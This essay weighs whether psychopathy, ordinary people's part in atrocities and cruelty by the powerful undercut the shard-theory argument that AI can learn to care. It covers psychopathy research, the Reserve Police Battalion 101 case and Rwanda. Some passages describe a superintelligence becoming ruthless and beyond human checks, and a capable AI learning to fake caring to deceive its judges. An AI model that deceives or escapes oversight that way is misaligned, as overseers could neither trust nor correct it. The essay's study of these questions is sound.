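# Psychopathy, Cruelty to Outsiders and Corruption by Power as Evidence on Whether AI Can Be Trained to Care

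## What do human vices have to do with training an AI to care?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what a specified party wants. That party may be a user, the company that built the system or humanity at large, and a system aligned with one may not be aligned with the others. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues call the problem urgent because people are giving important tasks to AI agents whose speed, scale and opacity make them very hard to supervise.

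Researchers in this field began arguing in 2022 about what human caring implies for AI. Most people care about somebody besides themselves, and much of that caring seems to develop as they learn. Some researchers took this as evidence that a machine could learn to care as well. Others replied that human kindness is too unreliable to be encouraging. Psychopaths lack it, ordinary people have suspended it long enough to carry out massacres, foreigners get less of it than neighbours do, and it is said to weaken in people whom nobody can punish. Whether these failings count against the idea that an AI could learn to care depends on exactly what the first group claimed, and that claim was modest.

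In this dispute, caring means valuing another's welfare for its own sake, not as a means to reward, reputation or safety. A shopkeeper who gives honest change only because cheating would lose him customers does not care about them in this sense, though people usually couldn't tell from his behavior.

### Reward and training

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a numerical signal called reward scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that actions followed by reward become more likely. This works even if the system does not want the reward or even represent it.

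Developers first train a language model to predict text. This is called self-supervised learning because the text itself supplies the right answers, so no human has to. Reinforcement learning from human feedback comes later. As *Value Internalization* (2024) describes it, people compare pairs of the model's outputs, their ratings train a second model to predict what people prefer, and that second model supplies the reward that tunes the first. The paper compares the raters to caregivers, which explains why alignment researchers became interested in childhood. A child who shares toys because her mother is watching has learned something different from a child who shares because her brother is sad. Mothers mostly see the sharing rather than the reason for it, and raters are in a similar position with a model's outputs.

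### The human existence proof

The case for looking at humans comes from *Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022), a series of essays that began to appear that July. Quintin Pope was a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and Alex Turner was a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. Turner wrote the opening essay and credited Pope with its tactic of asking how humans handle any given alignment problem.

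The essay opens with alignment theorists' question of how to specify a program that turns as much matter as possible into diamond. They chose diamond because it has a precise definition (carbon atoms, each bonded to four others), so that they could set aside the difficulty of saying what one values and focus on getting a machine to value it. The proposed solutions started from idealised mathematical agents. Turner thought this a strange place to start, because minds that value diamonds already exist. Something must have caused them to do so, even if nobody has worked out what. The same is true of minds that value other people.

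Turner made the point again with a thought experiment in which trained computers stand for humans. A visiting alien says that its people dealt with alignment some time ago. They built computers out of protein and trained them with something like reinforcement learning, on crude signals such as a detector for a certain carbohydrate. The alien has forgotten the details and can't promise that the method works at higher levels of intelligence, but it can leave a few billion of the trained computers behind. Turner thought alignment researchers should drop nearly everything else and study them.

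The human existence proof is that some humans care about others, and they learned to do so within their own lifetimes from a fairly simple system of inborn rewards, so a learning process can produce caring. The argument depends mostly on the claim about learning. If genes specified concern for others directly, kind people would still show that caring minds can exist, but they would be little evidence of what training can do.

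Turner gave a second reason to look at humans in *General alignment properties*, a short essay from the same series. He compared them with AIXI, a mathematical idealisation of a reasoner that weighs every computable hypothesis about its observations. Suppose a version of AIXI counts diamonds by looking for atoms in its best hypotheses. If those hypotheses come to describe a physics without atoms, it finds no diamonds, scores every course of action zero, and stops pursuing diamonds. Physicists who learn quantum mechanics, by contrast, still care about their friends. Human values evidently survive some very large changes of belief, but the critics would object that this doesn't show they survive large changes of circumstances.

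### Shard theory

Shard theory is Turner and Pope's attempt to fill in the middle step. They assume that most of the brain's fine wiring starts out roughly random, and that the brain learns both by predicting what it will sense next and by reinforcement from inborn reward circuits. On these assumptions, the genome cannot attach a reward to "my sister's happiness", because it cannot specify in advance where in a particular brain that concept will form. It can only attach rewards to cruder things, such as sugar on the tongue or perhaps the sight of a smile.

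Turner and Pope give the example of a baby with a pouch of apple juice. She happens to sip it and tastes sugar, and the reward strengthens whatever mental steps led to the sip. At first these are reflexes, such as reaching for juice she can see. Later, when she has a rough model of the room, she turns round and finds juice behind her, and the reward strengthens the turning as well. After many such episodes she has a cluster of habits and plans that steer her towards juice and are strongest in situations like those where she found it before. They call such a cluster a shard. On this account, a person's values are many shards of different strengths, which different situations activate. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives a social example, in which a friend's smile triggers reward and strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke,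 until in time the person values the friendship.

This is relevant to AI because of the claim that values can end up being about something other than the reward that formed them. The baby is rewarded for sugar on the tongue, but the reward strengthens her thoughts about juice. If someone offers her, as an adult, a brain implant that stimulates the sugar circuit directly, her liking for juice is a reason to refuse, because she would drink less juice with the implant. If the same holds for smiles and friends, a crude reward can produce a person who wants her friends to be well and would not settle for the feeling she gets when they are.

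Turner and Pope offered this as speculation and admitted to gaps. For example, they could not explain how the brain penalises sending an embarrassing text message, when nothing in the genome can recognise one. *The heritability of human values*, a critique from October 2022, raises a more general objection from behaviour genetics. It faults shard theory for leaning towards a "Blank Slate" picture of the mind, when twin studies find that genes account for a substantial share of the differences between people. The best available answer is that genes may vary the reward circuits or the settings of the learning process without containing the values themselves. Political attitudes, for example, are heritable, although nobody is born supporting a party. This answer preserves the role of learning, but it also implies that what people learn to value depends on circuits and settings that differ from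 birth. A learner in whom these were different, human or otherwise, might go through the same upbringing and not come to care.

Pope drew a bolder practical lesson in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2023). He thought the best way to align an AI with human values was to have it form values, as far as possible, by the same process that forms them in people. He compared this to copying a painting. A photograph matches the visible surface better than a second painter could, but the painter also reproduces the brushwork and the smell of the paint without being asked to. Since nobody can list everything that matters in human values, Pope preferred the painter's approach. He also thought that language models, which learn mostly by prediction and then a little by reinforcement, were already trained in a way that resembled how the brain learns.

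### The critics' reply

The top commenter on the opening essay disputed the premise that researchers had neglected humans. The commenter wrote that plenty of people had thought about how humans come to be aligned with one another and had concluded that the mechanisms would not carry over to AI. The commenter argued that humans have roughly similar amounts of power and are not very aligned with the interests of much weaker beings, such as animals. The commenter also would not expect much kindness from a person who had held all the power in the world since birth and had learned that destroying the opposition settles any conflict.

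When pressed for a mechanism, the commenter suggested one like insurance. A healthy, strong person has some reason to support a rule that everyone counts equally, because he may fall ill and need it. Once the rule exists, it also protects people who were never strong. An agent that was sure it would never become weak would not have this reason to support the rule.

Other critics have cited other failings. Put in order, the whole argument runs as follows.

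1. Some people never come to care about others, although they are intelligent and live among people who do.
2. People who do care about others will still take part in cruelty and killing when orders, comrades or a cause push them towards it.
3. People care less about outsiders than about their own group, and less again about weaker beings such as animals.
4. People treat others worse when nobody can punish them or when they hold great power.
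5. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human or human institution, would be an outsider to humanity, and nobody could check it by force.
6. Whatever makes human caring fail in these conditions would also act on an AI that had learned to care as humans do.
7. Therefore the fact that humans learn to care gives little reason to expect that a superintelligence trained to care would go on treating humans well.

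The evidence for the first premise is psychopathy, a personality pattern marked by callousness, shallow emotion and manipulation. It supports the critics most strongly if the cause lies in the learner. If bad homes produced every psychopath, AI developers could be encouraged, because the remedy would be to provide the training equivalent of a good home. Atrocities support the second premise only if the perpetrators loved their families and had no special taste for cruelty, since a massacre carried out entirely by psychopaths would show nothing beyond the first premise.

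The third premise draws on experiments about parochial empathy, the gap between a person's empathy for their own group and for an outside group. A gap that shrinks with experience would be much weaker evidence against the hopeful side than a fixed one. Turner and Pope expected some such gap. Most people would ruin a good pair of shoes to pull a drowning child from a pond, but few send the price of the shoes to a child abroad. Shard theory's explanation assumes that the rewards that taught people to help children came mostly from face-to-face encounters.

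For the fourth premise, critics cite studies of people who gain power and of people who escape accountability (a real chance of being seen and then punished or shamed). These studies may reflect a selection effect. If callous people are the ones who seek high office, we can learn little from the behaviour of tyrants about what power would do to someone kind. The essay's defenders also offered counterexamples. Many parents use their nearly total power over infants lovingly, and some people give up meat for the sake of animals that can do nothing for them in return. One defender nonetheless agreed that someone who had been all-powerful from birth would probably turn out badly.

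No study of humans can establish the fifth and sixth premises by itself. Voudouris and colleagues lend the fifth some support by observing that the social norms and institutions that constrain people do not yet constrain AI systems. Pope disputed the sixth. He pointed out that no bird can lift a ton, but the principles of bird flight gave us aircraft that can, so nobody can say how far caring will stretch without a detailed account of how it forms. (He also argued that the great variation in kindness among humans is a reason for optimism.) The flight argument is fair as far as it goes, but it also means that nobody can promise that caring will stretch without such an account.

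### Possible, typical, dependable

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing three claims about caring. Caring is *possible* if some learning process has produced some agent that cares. It is *typical* if the process produces such agents most of the time. It is *dependable* if an agent that cares keeps caring, and keeps acting on it, when the situation becomes strange, when nobody is watching, and when it could take whatever it liked.

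The human existence proof claims only that caring is possible. One person who learned to be kind is enough to establish this, however many psychopaths or tyrants there are. In the opening essay, Turner said he wanted to understand the mechanism, not to reason from the tolerable behaviour of people and dogs to the behaviour of slightly superhuman machines. Pope said in the AXRP interview that shard theory implies that prediction plus reinforcement is the kind of process that can yield real values. He said the theory can't imply much more, "because some humans are evil" and a theory that ruled out evil would be wrong about humans.

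Even committed pessimists accept that it may be possible to train an AI to care. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes says he expects future superintelligence to be a "ruthless sociopath" by default. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* traces the feeling that kindness is natural to a particular human social drive, which he calls Approval Reward. By "default" he means without techniques that nobody has yet invented, and in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* he looks for one by asking what reward function might give a machine something like human social drives.

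The vices bear on the other two claims. Psychopathy is mainly evidence about whether caring is typical. Atrocity, parochial empathy and the conduct of unaccountable or powerful people are evidence about whether it is dependable. The hopeful side sometimes went beyond its existence proof and made claims about dependability too. Pope, for example, told his interviewer that he expected to muddle through partly because human value formation seems so stable. The human record can count against that claim.

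For AI, caring that lapses under temptation is a more serious problem than a process that usually fails to produce caring. Such a process might still be good enough if developers could recognise when it had succeeded, because, as one of the essay's defenders remarked, the task is to align a single artificial system with weaker beings, not a whole civilisation of evolved ones. Caring that lapses would not be good enough, because a superintelligence would have the opportunity every day to do as it pleased. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, sees no way for people to coexist with superintelligent AI unless they make it care about them more than about itself. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) takes up his idea with a network that must first learn care as a child does. Although no one has managed to guarantee that a child's care will last, the network's designers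 intend its care, once learned, to stay fixed even when its own reward favours acting otherwise.

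## What does psychopathy show about where caring comes from?

Psychopathy is the best-documented case of people who seem not to care about anyone. Hervey Cleckley, an American psychiatrist, gave the modern description of it in the 1940s. The people he described felt no remorse or shame and could not love, but they seemed normal. They were charming and intelligent and had no delusions. Cleckley thought that some psychopaths never broke the law and that many criminals were not psychopaths.

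Robert Hare, a Canadian psychologist, turned this description into a rating scale, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R). An assessor interviews the person, reads the case files and scores each of 20 items 0, 1 or 2, for a total of 0 to 40. Researchers usually call someone who scores 30 or above a psychopath. Most items belong to one of two groups, called factors. Factor 1 covers charm, grandiosity, lying, manipulation and a lack of remorse and empathy. Factor 2 covers impulsiveness, irresponsibility and a long record of breaking rules.

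Hare developed the scale in prisons, which is why it has items for juvenile delinquency and violating parole. Factor 1 has only eight items. A man who lied to and used everyone he met, but kept his job and obeyed the law, could get the full 16 points on those items and still score far below 30. The total score alone is therefore a poor measure of caring, though most of the research relies on it.

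### How common it is

Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, pooled 15 studies of 11,497 adults outside prisons and clinics and estimated the rate of psychopathy at 4.5%. Rates in individual samples ranged from 0% to 21%. The average was 1.2% in studies that used the PCL-R or its short version, and 5.4% in studies that used other instruments, mostly self-report questionnaires.

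The instruments may not explain all of that gap. Students had a high rate (8.1%, against 1.9% in ordinary community samples), and none of the student samples used the PCL-R. When Sanz-García and colleagues analysed instrument and sample type together, the effect of the instrument fell just short of statistical significance. The highest rate, 12.9%, was among managers, purchasing staff and advertising workers, but it rests on three studies and 668 people. In the PCL-R's North American reference samples, about 16% of male prisoners and 10% of female prisoners scored 30 or more.

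Any count of psychopaths depends on a somewhat arbitrary cutoff, as a count of tall people does, because most of the evidence suggests that psychopathy is the far end of ordinary personality and has no natural boundary.

### Genes and upbringing

In *Evidence for substantial genetic risk for psychopathy in 7-year-olds* (2005), Essi Viding and colleagues used twins to find out how much callousness depends on genes. Teachers rated 3,687 pairs for antisocial behaviour and for callous-unemotional traits, meaning low guilt, low empathy and shallow emotion. The researchers picked out the 612 children who scored at least 1.3 standard deviations above the average for callousness, roughly the top tenth, and checked how callous their twins were. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If genes contribute to callousness,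 the identical twins of very callous children should be more callous than the fraternal twins of such children.

In the twin study, genes accounted for an estimated 67% of the gap between the callous group and the average child. For antisocial behaviour, the genetic estimate was 81% among children who were also callous, and the home the twins shared made no measurable difference. Among antisocial children who were not callous, genes accounted for only about 30% and the shared home for about as much.

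Heritability is the share of the differences within a particular population that is associated with genetic differences, so these figures don't measure how little upbringing can do. Phenylketonuria, for example, is a genetic disorder that used to cause severe brain damage, and a special diet from infancy now prevents most of it. Before anyone knew about the diet, a twin study would have found the damage almost entirely heritable. Viding's estimates likewise apply to the homes and schools those children had, and an upbringing that none of them received might have had a large effect.

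There is some direct evidence that parenting affects how callous a child becomes. ACAMH's *Genetic and environmental influences on callous-unemotional traits vary with age*, a research summary from a British child mental health association, cites a study of identical twins by Rebecca Waller and colleagues. The twin who got less warmth from a parent tended to be more callous. Genes can't explain a difference between identical twins, although a parent may be less warm towards a child who was already cold.

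Adoption studies remove another confound, which is that warm parents may pass on genes that make their children warm. In 2016, Luke Hyde and colleagues reported on 561 adoptive families in the United States. Toddlers whose biological mothers had a history of antisocial behaviour showed more callous-unemotional behaviour at 27 months, even though they had had little or no contact with those mothers. Toddlers whose adoptive mothers gave more praise and other positive reinforcement showed less. When adoptive mothers gave a lot of it, the biological mother's history did not predict callous-unemotional behaviour.

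This result gives some hope that good training can make up for an unpromising learner. But the children were two years old, few of them will become psychopaths, and nobody randomly assigned the mothers to praise more or less. The critics' first premise would be strongest if the cause of psychopathy lay entirely in the learner. On this evidence, part of it does, but some of these children seem to need a better upbringing than most children need. The remaining question is whether such an upbringing exists for the hardest cases.

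### Treatment

Clinicians have mostly regarded psychopaths as immune to treatment (Larsen 2019, *Psychopathy Treatment and the Stigma of Yesterday's Research*). Much of that reputation comes from a Canadian programme of the 1960s and 1970s, in which patients at a maximum-security hospital ran long, intense group sessions for one another. Marnie Rice and colleagues reported in 1992 that 77% of the treated psychopaths later committed violent offences, against 55% of comparable psychopaths who had gone to prison instead. Among offenders who were not psychopaths, the treated group did better than the untreated one. A common reading is that the programme taught psychopaths to manipulate people more skilfully, but it was too unusual for its results to be good evidence about treatment in general.

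A later result points the other way. In 2006 Michael Caldwell and colleagues compared 141 young offenders in Wisconsin with high scores on the youth version of the checklist. Some had been through an intensive programme that relied on frequent small rewards for good behaviour, and the others had received the usual treatment in juvenile institutions. Over two years, those who had received the usual treatment were about twice as likely to commit a violent offence as those who had been through the programme. Neither this study nor the Canadian one assigned people at random, though Caldwell's team tried to correct for that statistically.

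Both studies counted offences. A boy who stops hitting people because he has learned he will lose privileges for it is safer to live with, but he may still not care about anyone. Treatment research has so far shown that callous people can learn to do less harm, but it has revealed much less about whether they can learn to care about the harm they do.

### Empathy on request

In a 2013 study, Harma Meffert and colleagues scanned the brains of 18 offenders with psychopathy and 26 comparison subjects to test whether people with psychopathy lack the capacity for empathy or merely fail to use it. According to the University of Groningen's *People with psychopathy can empathize with others* (2013), participants first watched films of one hand touching another in a loving, dismissive, painful or neutral way. The researchers then asked them to empathise with the people in the films and showed the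 films again. Finally, a researcher touched the participants' own hands in similar ways to locate the brain regions each person used to process his own experience.

Without instructions, the offenders showed less activity than the comparison group in brain regions for movement, emotion and touch, but they showed nearly as much when asked to empathise. Christian Keysers, who supervised the work, compared their empathy to a switch that seems to be off by default (Yandell, in *Getting Psychopaths to Empathize*).

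Another scanning study soon produced less hopeful results. Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, showed 121 male prisoners pictures of everyday accidents, such as a finger caught in a door. Prisoners who scored 30 or more on the PCL-R responded typically when they imagined the accident happening to themselves. When they imagined it happening to someone else, their response was atypical, and men with higher Factor 1 scores responded more weakly in the amygdala and insula, two regions that earlier research had linked to emotion. Among the prisoners who scored 30 or more, Factor 1 also predicted activity in the ventral striatum, which is involved in reward. Many things besides pleasure activate this region, so the result doesn't establish that these men enjoyed the thought.

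The two studies used different material and small groups of psychopaths, so neither refutes the other. Both also infer empathy from blood flow, so *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* calls the interpretation of Meffert's result somewhat speculative, but consistent with other work. Behavioural tests show something similar. According to *Rational, emotional, or both?*, people with strong psychopathic traits do about as well as others when they are told to take someone's perspective, but considerably worse when it is left to them.

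How people share money is better evidence of whether any of this affects conduct. In *Empathy and altruistic behavior in antisocial violent offenders with psychopathic traits* (Mayer, 2018), violent offenders and a comparison group watched videos, some of them designed to arouse empathy. After each video they played a dictator game, in which one player divides a sum and the other has to accept the division. The offenders gave less overall, but the empathy videos substantially raised giving in both groups. The experimenter provided the cue for empathy, whereas in ordinary life a person has to supply it himself. An agent that can represent another's pain accurately but does so only on request would be very good at manipulating people, and they couldn't rely on it as a friend.

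Abigail Marsh, a psychologist at Georgetown University, has studied people at the other extreme, who gave a kidney to a stranger. In 2014 she and her colleagues compared 19 donors with 20 other people. The donors had a larger right amygdala, and it responded more strongly to frightened faces. Earlier studies had reported a smaller and less responsive amygdala in psychopaths. In later work, the donors chose between keeping money and sharing it with people who ranged from close friends to near strangers. Most people give up less for more distant recipients, but the donors' generosity fell much more slowly.

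The brain findings come from small groups and need repeating. The kidney donation itself is stronger evidence, because the donor undergoes surgery for someone who may never be able to return the favour. Marsh places people on a single scale of concern for others, with psychopaths near the bottom, kidney donors near the top and most people in between. If that is right, whatever goes wrong in psychopathy also varies among healthy people.

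### The case against the diagnosis

Larsen doubts that psychopathy is a real condition, and in *Psychopathy Unmasked* (2025) he argues that courts should stop using the diagnosis. He told the University of Chicago podcast Big Brains that researchers had promoted it by claiming that psychopaths are extraordinarily dangerous, cannot be treated, have a moral or emotional deficit, have a brain disorder, and have a condition that science largely understands. He thinks the evidence supports none of these claims. For example, he says that people above and below the diagnostic cut-off reoffend at rates too similar to tell the two groups apart.

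His evidence on the brain is particularly damaging to the popular picture. *The Neuroscience of Psychopathy Has a Spin Problem* describes how he and three colleagues collected 38 studies of brain structure that used the PCL. Of the 791 effects in those studies, 64% were null, meaning there was no statistically significant relationship. Review articles from the same period reported only about 9% null effects on average, and 19 of the 45 reviews mentioned none. Lawyers and clinicians who read the reviews would have got a badly distorted idea of the research.

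The evidence on empathy is even worse for the standard account, which defines psychopathy by a lack of empathy. In *Why we may be looking at psychopathy all wrong*, Green discusses a recent review of 66 studies, covering 5,711 people assessed with Hare's checklist, in which 89% of tests failed to show that people with psychopathic traits had less empathy.

Null results need some care, however. At the usual threshold for significance, about 95% of tests should come out null if there is no difference. The 89% for empathy is close to that, but the 64% for brain structure is well below it. Larsen argues that the positive brain results often point in opposite directions and could reflect drug use, medication or head injuries. The empathy studies averaged fewer than 90 people, which is usually too few to detect a modest difference. So the reviews are strong evidence against a large, uniform deficit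 of the kind films portray, and weaker evidence against a small one.

Ava Green, a forensic psychologist at City St George's in London, replies that the tests are mostly at fault. Recognising an emotion in a photograph of someone's eyes is easy to measure, but it differs from caring that the person is upset, especially when there is something to gain by ignoring it. She suggests that people with psychopathy may have basic empathy and turn it off when that suits them, which is close to Keysers's reading of the scans. She also thinks that researchers who expect a clean break between two groups won't find one if the traits lie on a continuum. The journalist Cooperman (2026), in *Time to Turn Psychopathy Over to AI?*, questions how many real psychopaths would volunteer for a study and answer candidly.

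These points are reasonable, but they would be more convincing if studies outside the laboratory had found what laboratory studies missed. Vize and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked people about their feelings and behaviour during daily life. According to *Practical Contributions of Psychopathy Research*, a commentary on the study, psychopathic traits explained very little of the answers. The participants were not prisoners and reported on themselves, so this doesn't settle the matter. Still, defenders of the diagnosis should be able to say what result would count against it.

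This criticism applies less to Viding's twin findings than to the brain scans, because the twin findings use teachers' ratings of children and don't depend on the adult checklist or any cut-off for adults. They establish that callous conduct, as teachers see it, is heritable, but not that callous children are unable to feel for others.

If Larsen is right, critics of the human existence proof lose their clearest example of people who cannot learn to care. But this should give the hopeful side little comfort, because, as Cooperman observes, it would also mean that people who do terrible things know what their victims feel and do them anyway. Their cruelty would then be further evidence that ordinary caring is unreliable.

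### Does caring need special machinery?

In Decety and colleagues' study, the prisoners with the highest psychopathy scores had an average IQ of 103, a little above the other groups. The researchers excluded anyone with an IQ below 80, so the average isn't evidence about the intelligence of psychopaths in general, but it shows that a person can have normal intelligence and be severely callous. One might infer that caring depends on a special inborn mechanism, which psychopaths lack and which an AI would also lack unless somebody built it. Byrnes's prediction of ruthless AI relies on a similar idea.

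Some intelligent people do not care about others, so intelligence alone does not produce caring, and nobody should expect a machine to become kind merely by becoming more intelligent. That part of the inference is sound, but it does not follow that psychopaths lack machinery specific to caring. A child who learned poorly from punishment, or who paid little attention to faces, might miss most of the lessons from which other children learn to care. A general problem with learning or attention would then look like the lack of a specifically moral ability. Meffert's results raise another possibility, that psychopaths mostly have the capacity but only a weak motive to use it.

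In October 2022, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller criticised shard theory for its "Blank Slate" leanings, arguing that genes do far more than supply a few crude rewards. He cited a 2015 analysis of twin studies covering 17,804 traits, in which the average heritability was 0.49 and the shared family environment usually made a negligible difference. He listed moral and political values among the heritable traits. He also argued that heritability generally rises as people grow up, whereas it should fall if genes lay the foundations and experience does the rest. And he rejected Turner and Pope's argument that the genome cannot specify values because it cannot find the relevant concepts in a finished brain. Genes build a retina without first inspecting a finished one, he replied, and he saw no reason they could not build a value the same way.

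Byrnes replied that heritability should rise with age, because learning brings out genetic differences over time. Suppose Alice's inborn rewards would make authoritarian ideas appealing to her, but she never hears any during a sheltered childhood. She won't be an authoritarian child, but by middle age she has met many people and read widely, and has probably come across those ideas.

He also guessed that describing the inborn reward circuits would take thousands of lines of code, and describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions. Turner and Pope did not dispute that values are heritable, and guessed that genes explain about half of the variation. They claimed only that genes must influence values indirectly.

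Miller objected that evolution can rely on regular features of the world, such as gravity or the presence of other people, to finish building what the genes begin. He thought that calling the result "learned" tends to stop people from asking what it evolved to do. This is a fair complaint about emphasis, but the existence proof still holds, because a brain that depends on other people to complete its development needs experience to care.

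Twin studies can't show how much inborn machinery everyone shares, because they measure only differences between people. Genes build legs, but the number of legs is hardly heritable, since nearly everyone is born with two and most people with fewer have had an accident or illness. Twin studies would also miss a reward circuit for social life that all humans had in the same form. The high heritability of callousness is therefore compatible with a large shared inborn basis for caring, and with a small one that works differently from person to person.

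For AI, the practical difference is how much somebody would have to design. If Byrnes is roughly right, developers would have to design an intricate but finite set of rewards, which nobody yet knows how to write down. He noted that developers would have one advantage over parents, who can't directly change their children's reward circuits or read their deepest thoughts. Developers choose the reward function themselves, though they too would need to see what the system was thinking to reward the right things.

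### Is caring the usual result of learning?

The more hopeful inference is that human learning nearly always produces caring, which may seem to follow if only 1% to 5% of adults are psychopaths.

The prevalence figures for psychopathy add little to the evidence that most people care about somebody, because the checklist was never meant to show that everyone below the cut-off is caring. In Decety and colleagues' study, the group with low psychopathy consisted of prisoners who scored up to 20 out of 40, and someone can score less than that and still be quite indifferent to other people. The good reason to believe that most people care about somebody comes from everyday life and the way people treat their families and friends.

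Even if most people care about others, they are learners with human reward circuits who spent years depending on other people. The twin and adoption findings suggest that outcomes shift when either the learner or the upbringing changes, even among humans. The low rate of psychopathy is therefore weak evidence about how training would turn out for a different kind of learner, such as an AI.

A commenter on the shard theory essays gave a more interesting reason for hope, which is that "perfect psychopaths" arguably do not exist. Such a person would have no concern for others but would be intelligent enough to behave exactly like a decent person 99.9% of the time and betray people only when he had the most to gain. Real people without concern for others seem unable to do this, and they give themselves away even when they know that someone is judging their character. The commenter cited Jessica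 Livingston, a founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, whose husband Paul Graham says she can see through almost any faker at once.

The commenter suggested several reasons for this. Some honest behaviour requires a sacrifice to imitate, such as praising a rival when there is nothing to gain, or volunteering a fault that nobody would have found. People who have never felt guilt also find it hard to talk about it convincingly, just as a person with no sense of smell would struggle to discuss perfume. And people cannot change their traits at will. The boldness and insensitivity to punishment that a manipulator may need also make him careless. The commenter thought evolution pushed people towards being either mostly honest or mostly deceitful, because a mind suited to one is bad at the other.

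If this is true, it matters a lot for alignment, because developers would have a way to spot the systems that had not learned to care. The evidence is thin, though, and the commenter called the explanation armchair psychology. A psychopath who deceived everyone perfectly would be recorded as kind, so the absence of known cases proves very little. Imperfect deception can also work for a long time. Green remarks that employers may promote people with psychopathic traits because they seem charming and reliable to their superiors, while the staff below them suffer.

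The argument also depends on deceivers and judges being about equally capable. People evolved among others about as clever as themselves, who had strong reasons to become good at reading character. The commenter accepted that someone better at learning and more in control of his own mind could escape these limits, and that a sufficiently capable AI might learn to "fake everything". The proposed remedy was to recreate the human conditions in training, with judges whose abilities kept pace with those of the systems they judged.

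## Why do ordinary people take part in atrocities?

Psychopaths are so rare that a government that wanted to kill a whole people would need many helpers who were not psychopaths. The critics' second premise is about these helpers. Historians know an unusual amount about one group of them because West German investigators questioned 210 of its former members in the 1960s and early 1970s.

### Reserve Police Battalion 101

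The battalion had about 500 men, all from Hamburg, who had not been picked or trained for murder. Browning (1991), in *One Day in Jozefow*, used the interrogations to work out who they were. Their average age was 39, and the army considered most of them too old for the front. Most were dockers, lorry drivers, warehouse workers, salesmen or clerks, and many had families. About a quarter belonged to the Nazi Party. They had grown up before the Nazis took power, in one of the least Nazified cities in Germany.

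At dawn on 13 July 1942 their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, assembled them at the Polish village of Józefów. Fighting back tears, he told them to send the young Jewish men to a labour camp and to shoot everybody else, about 1,500 women, children and old people. He then offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. One man stepped forward, and his captain began to berate him. Trapp silenced the captain, and ten or twelve others followed, so about one man in forty accepted the offer.

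More men got out of the shooting during the day. Some asked a sergeant for guard duty, some stayed near the trucks and looked busy, and some stopped after killing one or two people. In his 1992 book *Ordinary Men*, Browning estimated that 10% to 20% of those assigned to the firing squads avoided or gave up shooting, while the rest continued until the killing was finished.

Fear of punishment explains little of this. Men who refused got extra guard duty and unpleasant assignments, and one said he was passed over for promotion. A lieutenant who refused asked the next day to go home to Hamburg, where his superiors promoted him. Browning puts more weight on conformity and careerism. One shooter said he hadn't wanted his comrades to think he was a coward. Two men who refused said they had businesses to go back to and didn't need careers in the police.

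The policemen Browning describes in *Ordinary Men*, extracted in The Montreal Review, became brutal by killing. Those who shot all day during the massacre at Józefów found later massacres much easier. Browning also considers the common explanation that war brutalises soldiers until they can do anything, but few of the policemen had seen combat before Józefów.

Daniel Goldhagen, a political scientist then at Harvard, read the same interrogations but concluded in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) that the men killed because they thought it was right. On his account, German culture had long contained an "eliminationist" antisemitism, which held that Jews were a deadly danger and had to be removed. He distrusted the accused men's claims that they had been reluctant, and he pointed to cruelty that nobody had ordered and to photographs the men took of what they did.

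Browning had already conceded that the interrogators hardly asked about antisemitism, so the men's silence on it doesn't show whether it motivated them. His main reply to Goldhagen was that people with a different history did the same things. The battalion included a few men from Luxembourg, who seem to have behaved much like the Germans, and the Ukrainians, Latvians and Lithuanians whom the Germans recruited from prisoner-of-war camps cleared ghettos with great brutality. Frydel, in *Ordinary Men?*, extends the comparison to the Polish police who served under the Germans. This is good evidence against a specifically German cause, but it doesn't rule out hatred as a motive, because many of these men came from places that had their own antisemitism. The policemen's distress doesn't rule it out either, because a man can be sick at the sight of blood and still believe that the killing is justified.

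### Rwanda

In 1994 Rwanda's government organised the killing of at least 500,000 people, most of them from the Tutsi minority, in about 100 days. Civilians from the Hutu majority did much of the killing. Some officials of the next government put the number of perpetrators at three million, which would have been every Hutu adult in the country.

Straus (2004), in *How many perpetrators were there in the Rwandan genocide?*, tried to replace such guesses with a calculation. He interviewed 210 convicted prisoners who had confessed, choosing them at random where he could, and asked how many people had joined in their attack. Since he did not ask for names, they had little reason to lie. On average, 22 people from a given *cellule*, the smallest unit of local government, took part in an attack. Multiplying this by the 5,852 cellules where he judged that genocide took place gives 128,744 people.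 He then raised the figure to 30 to 35 per cellule, because the groups changed from day to day, added 10,000 soldiers and militiamen, and made a small deduction for areas with few Tutsi or an early rebel victory. His final estimate was 175,000 to 210,000 perpetrators, or 14% to 17% of Hutu men aged 18 to 54. The increase from 22 to between 30 and 35 was his informed guess, and it accounts for roughly a third of the total.

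Later researchers have had much better records. *Analyzing Participation in the 1994 Genocide in Rwanda* (Nyseth Nzitatira, Edgerton and Frizzell, 2023) matched the files of about 1.6 million trials in the *gacaca* courts, which Rwanda set up to try genocide suspects. It estimates that the courts found between 229,000 and 234,000 people guilty of violence, and more than 600,000 others guilty only of property crimes such as looting. Two other recent estimates of the number of violent participants are far higher, at 423,000 and 510,000. The participants' median age was 34, which contradicts the popular picture of a genocide by youth militias.

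Psychopathy can't account for this many perpetrators. Even if the pooled estimate of 4.5% held for Hutu men and every psychopath among them took part, psychopaths would have made up at most about a third of the perpetrators in Straus's estimate.

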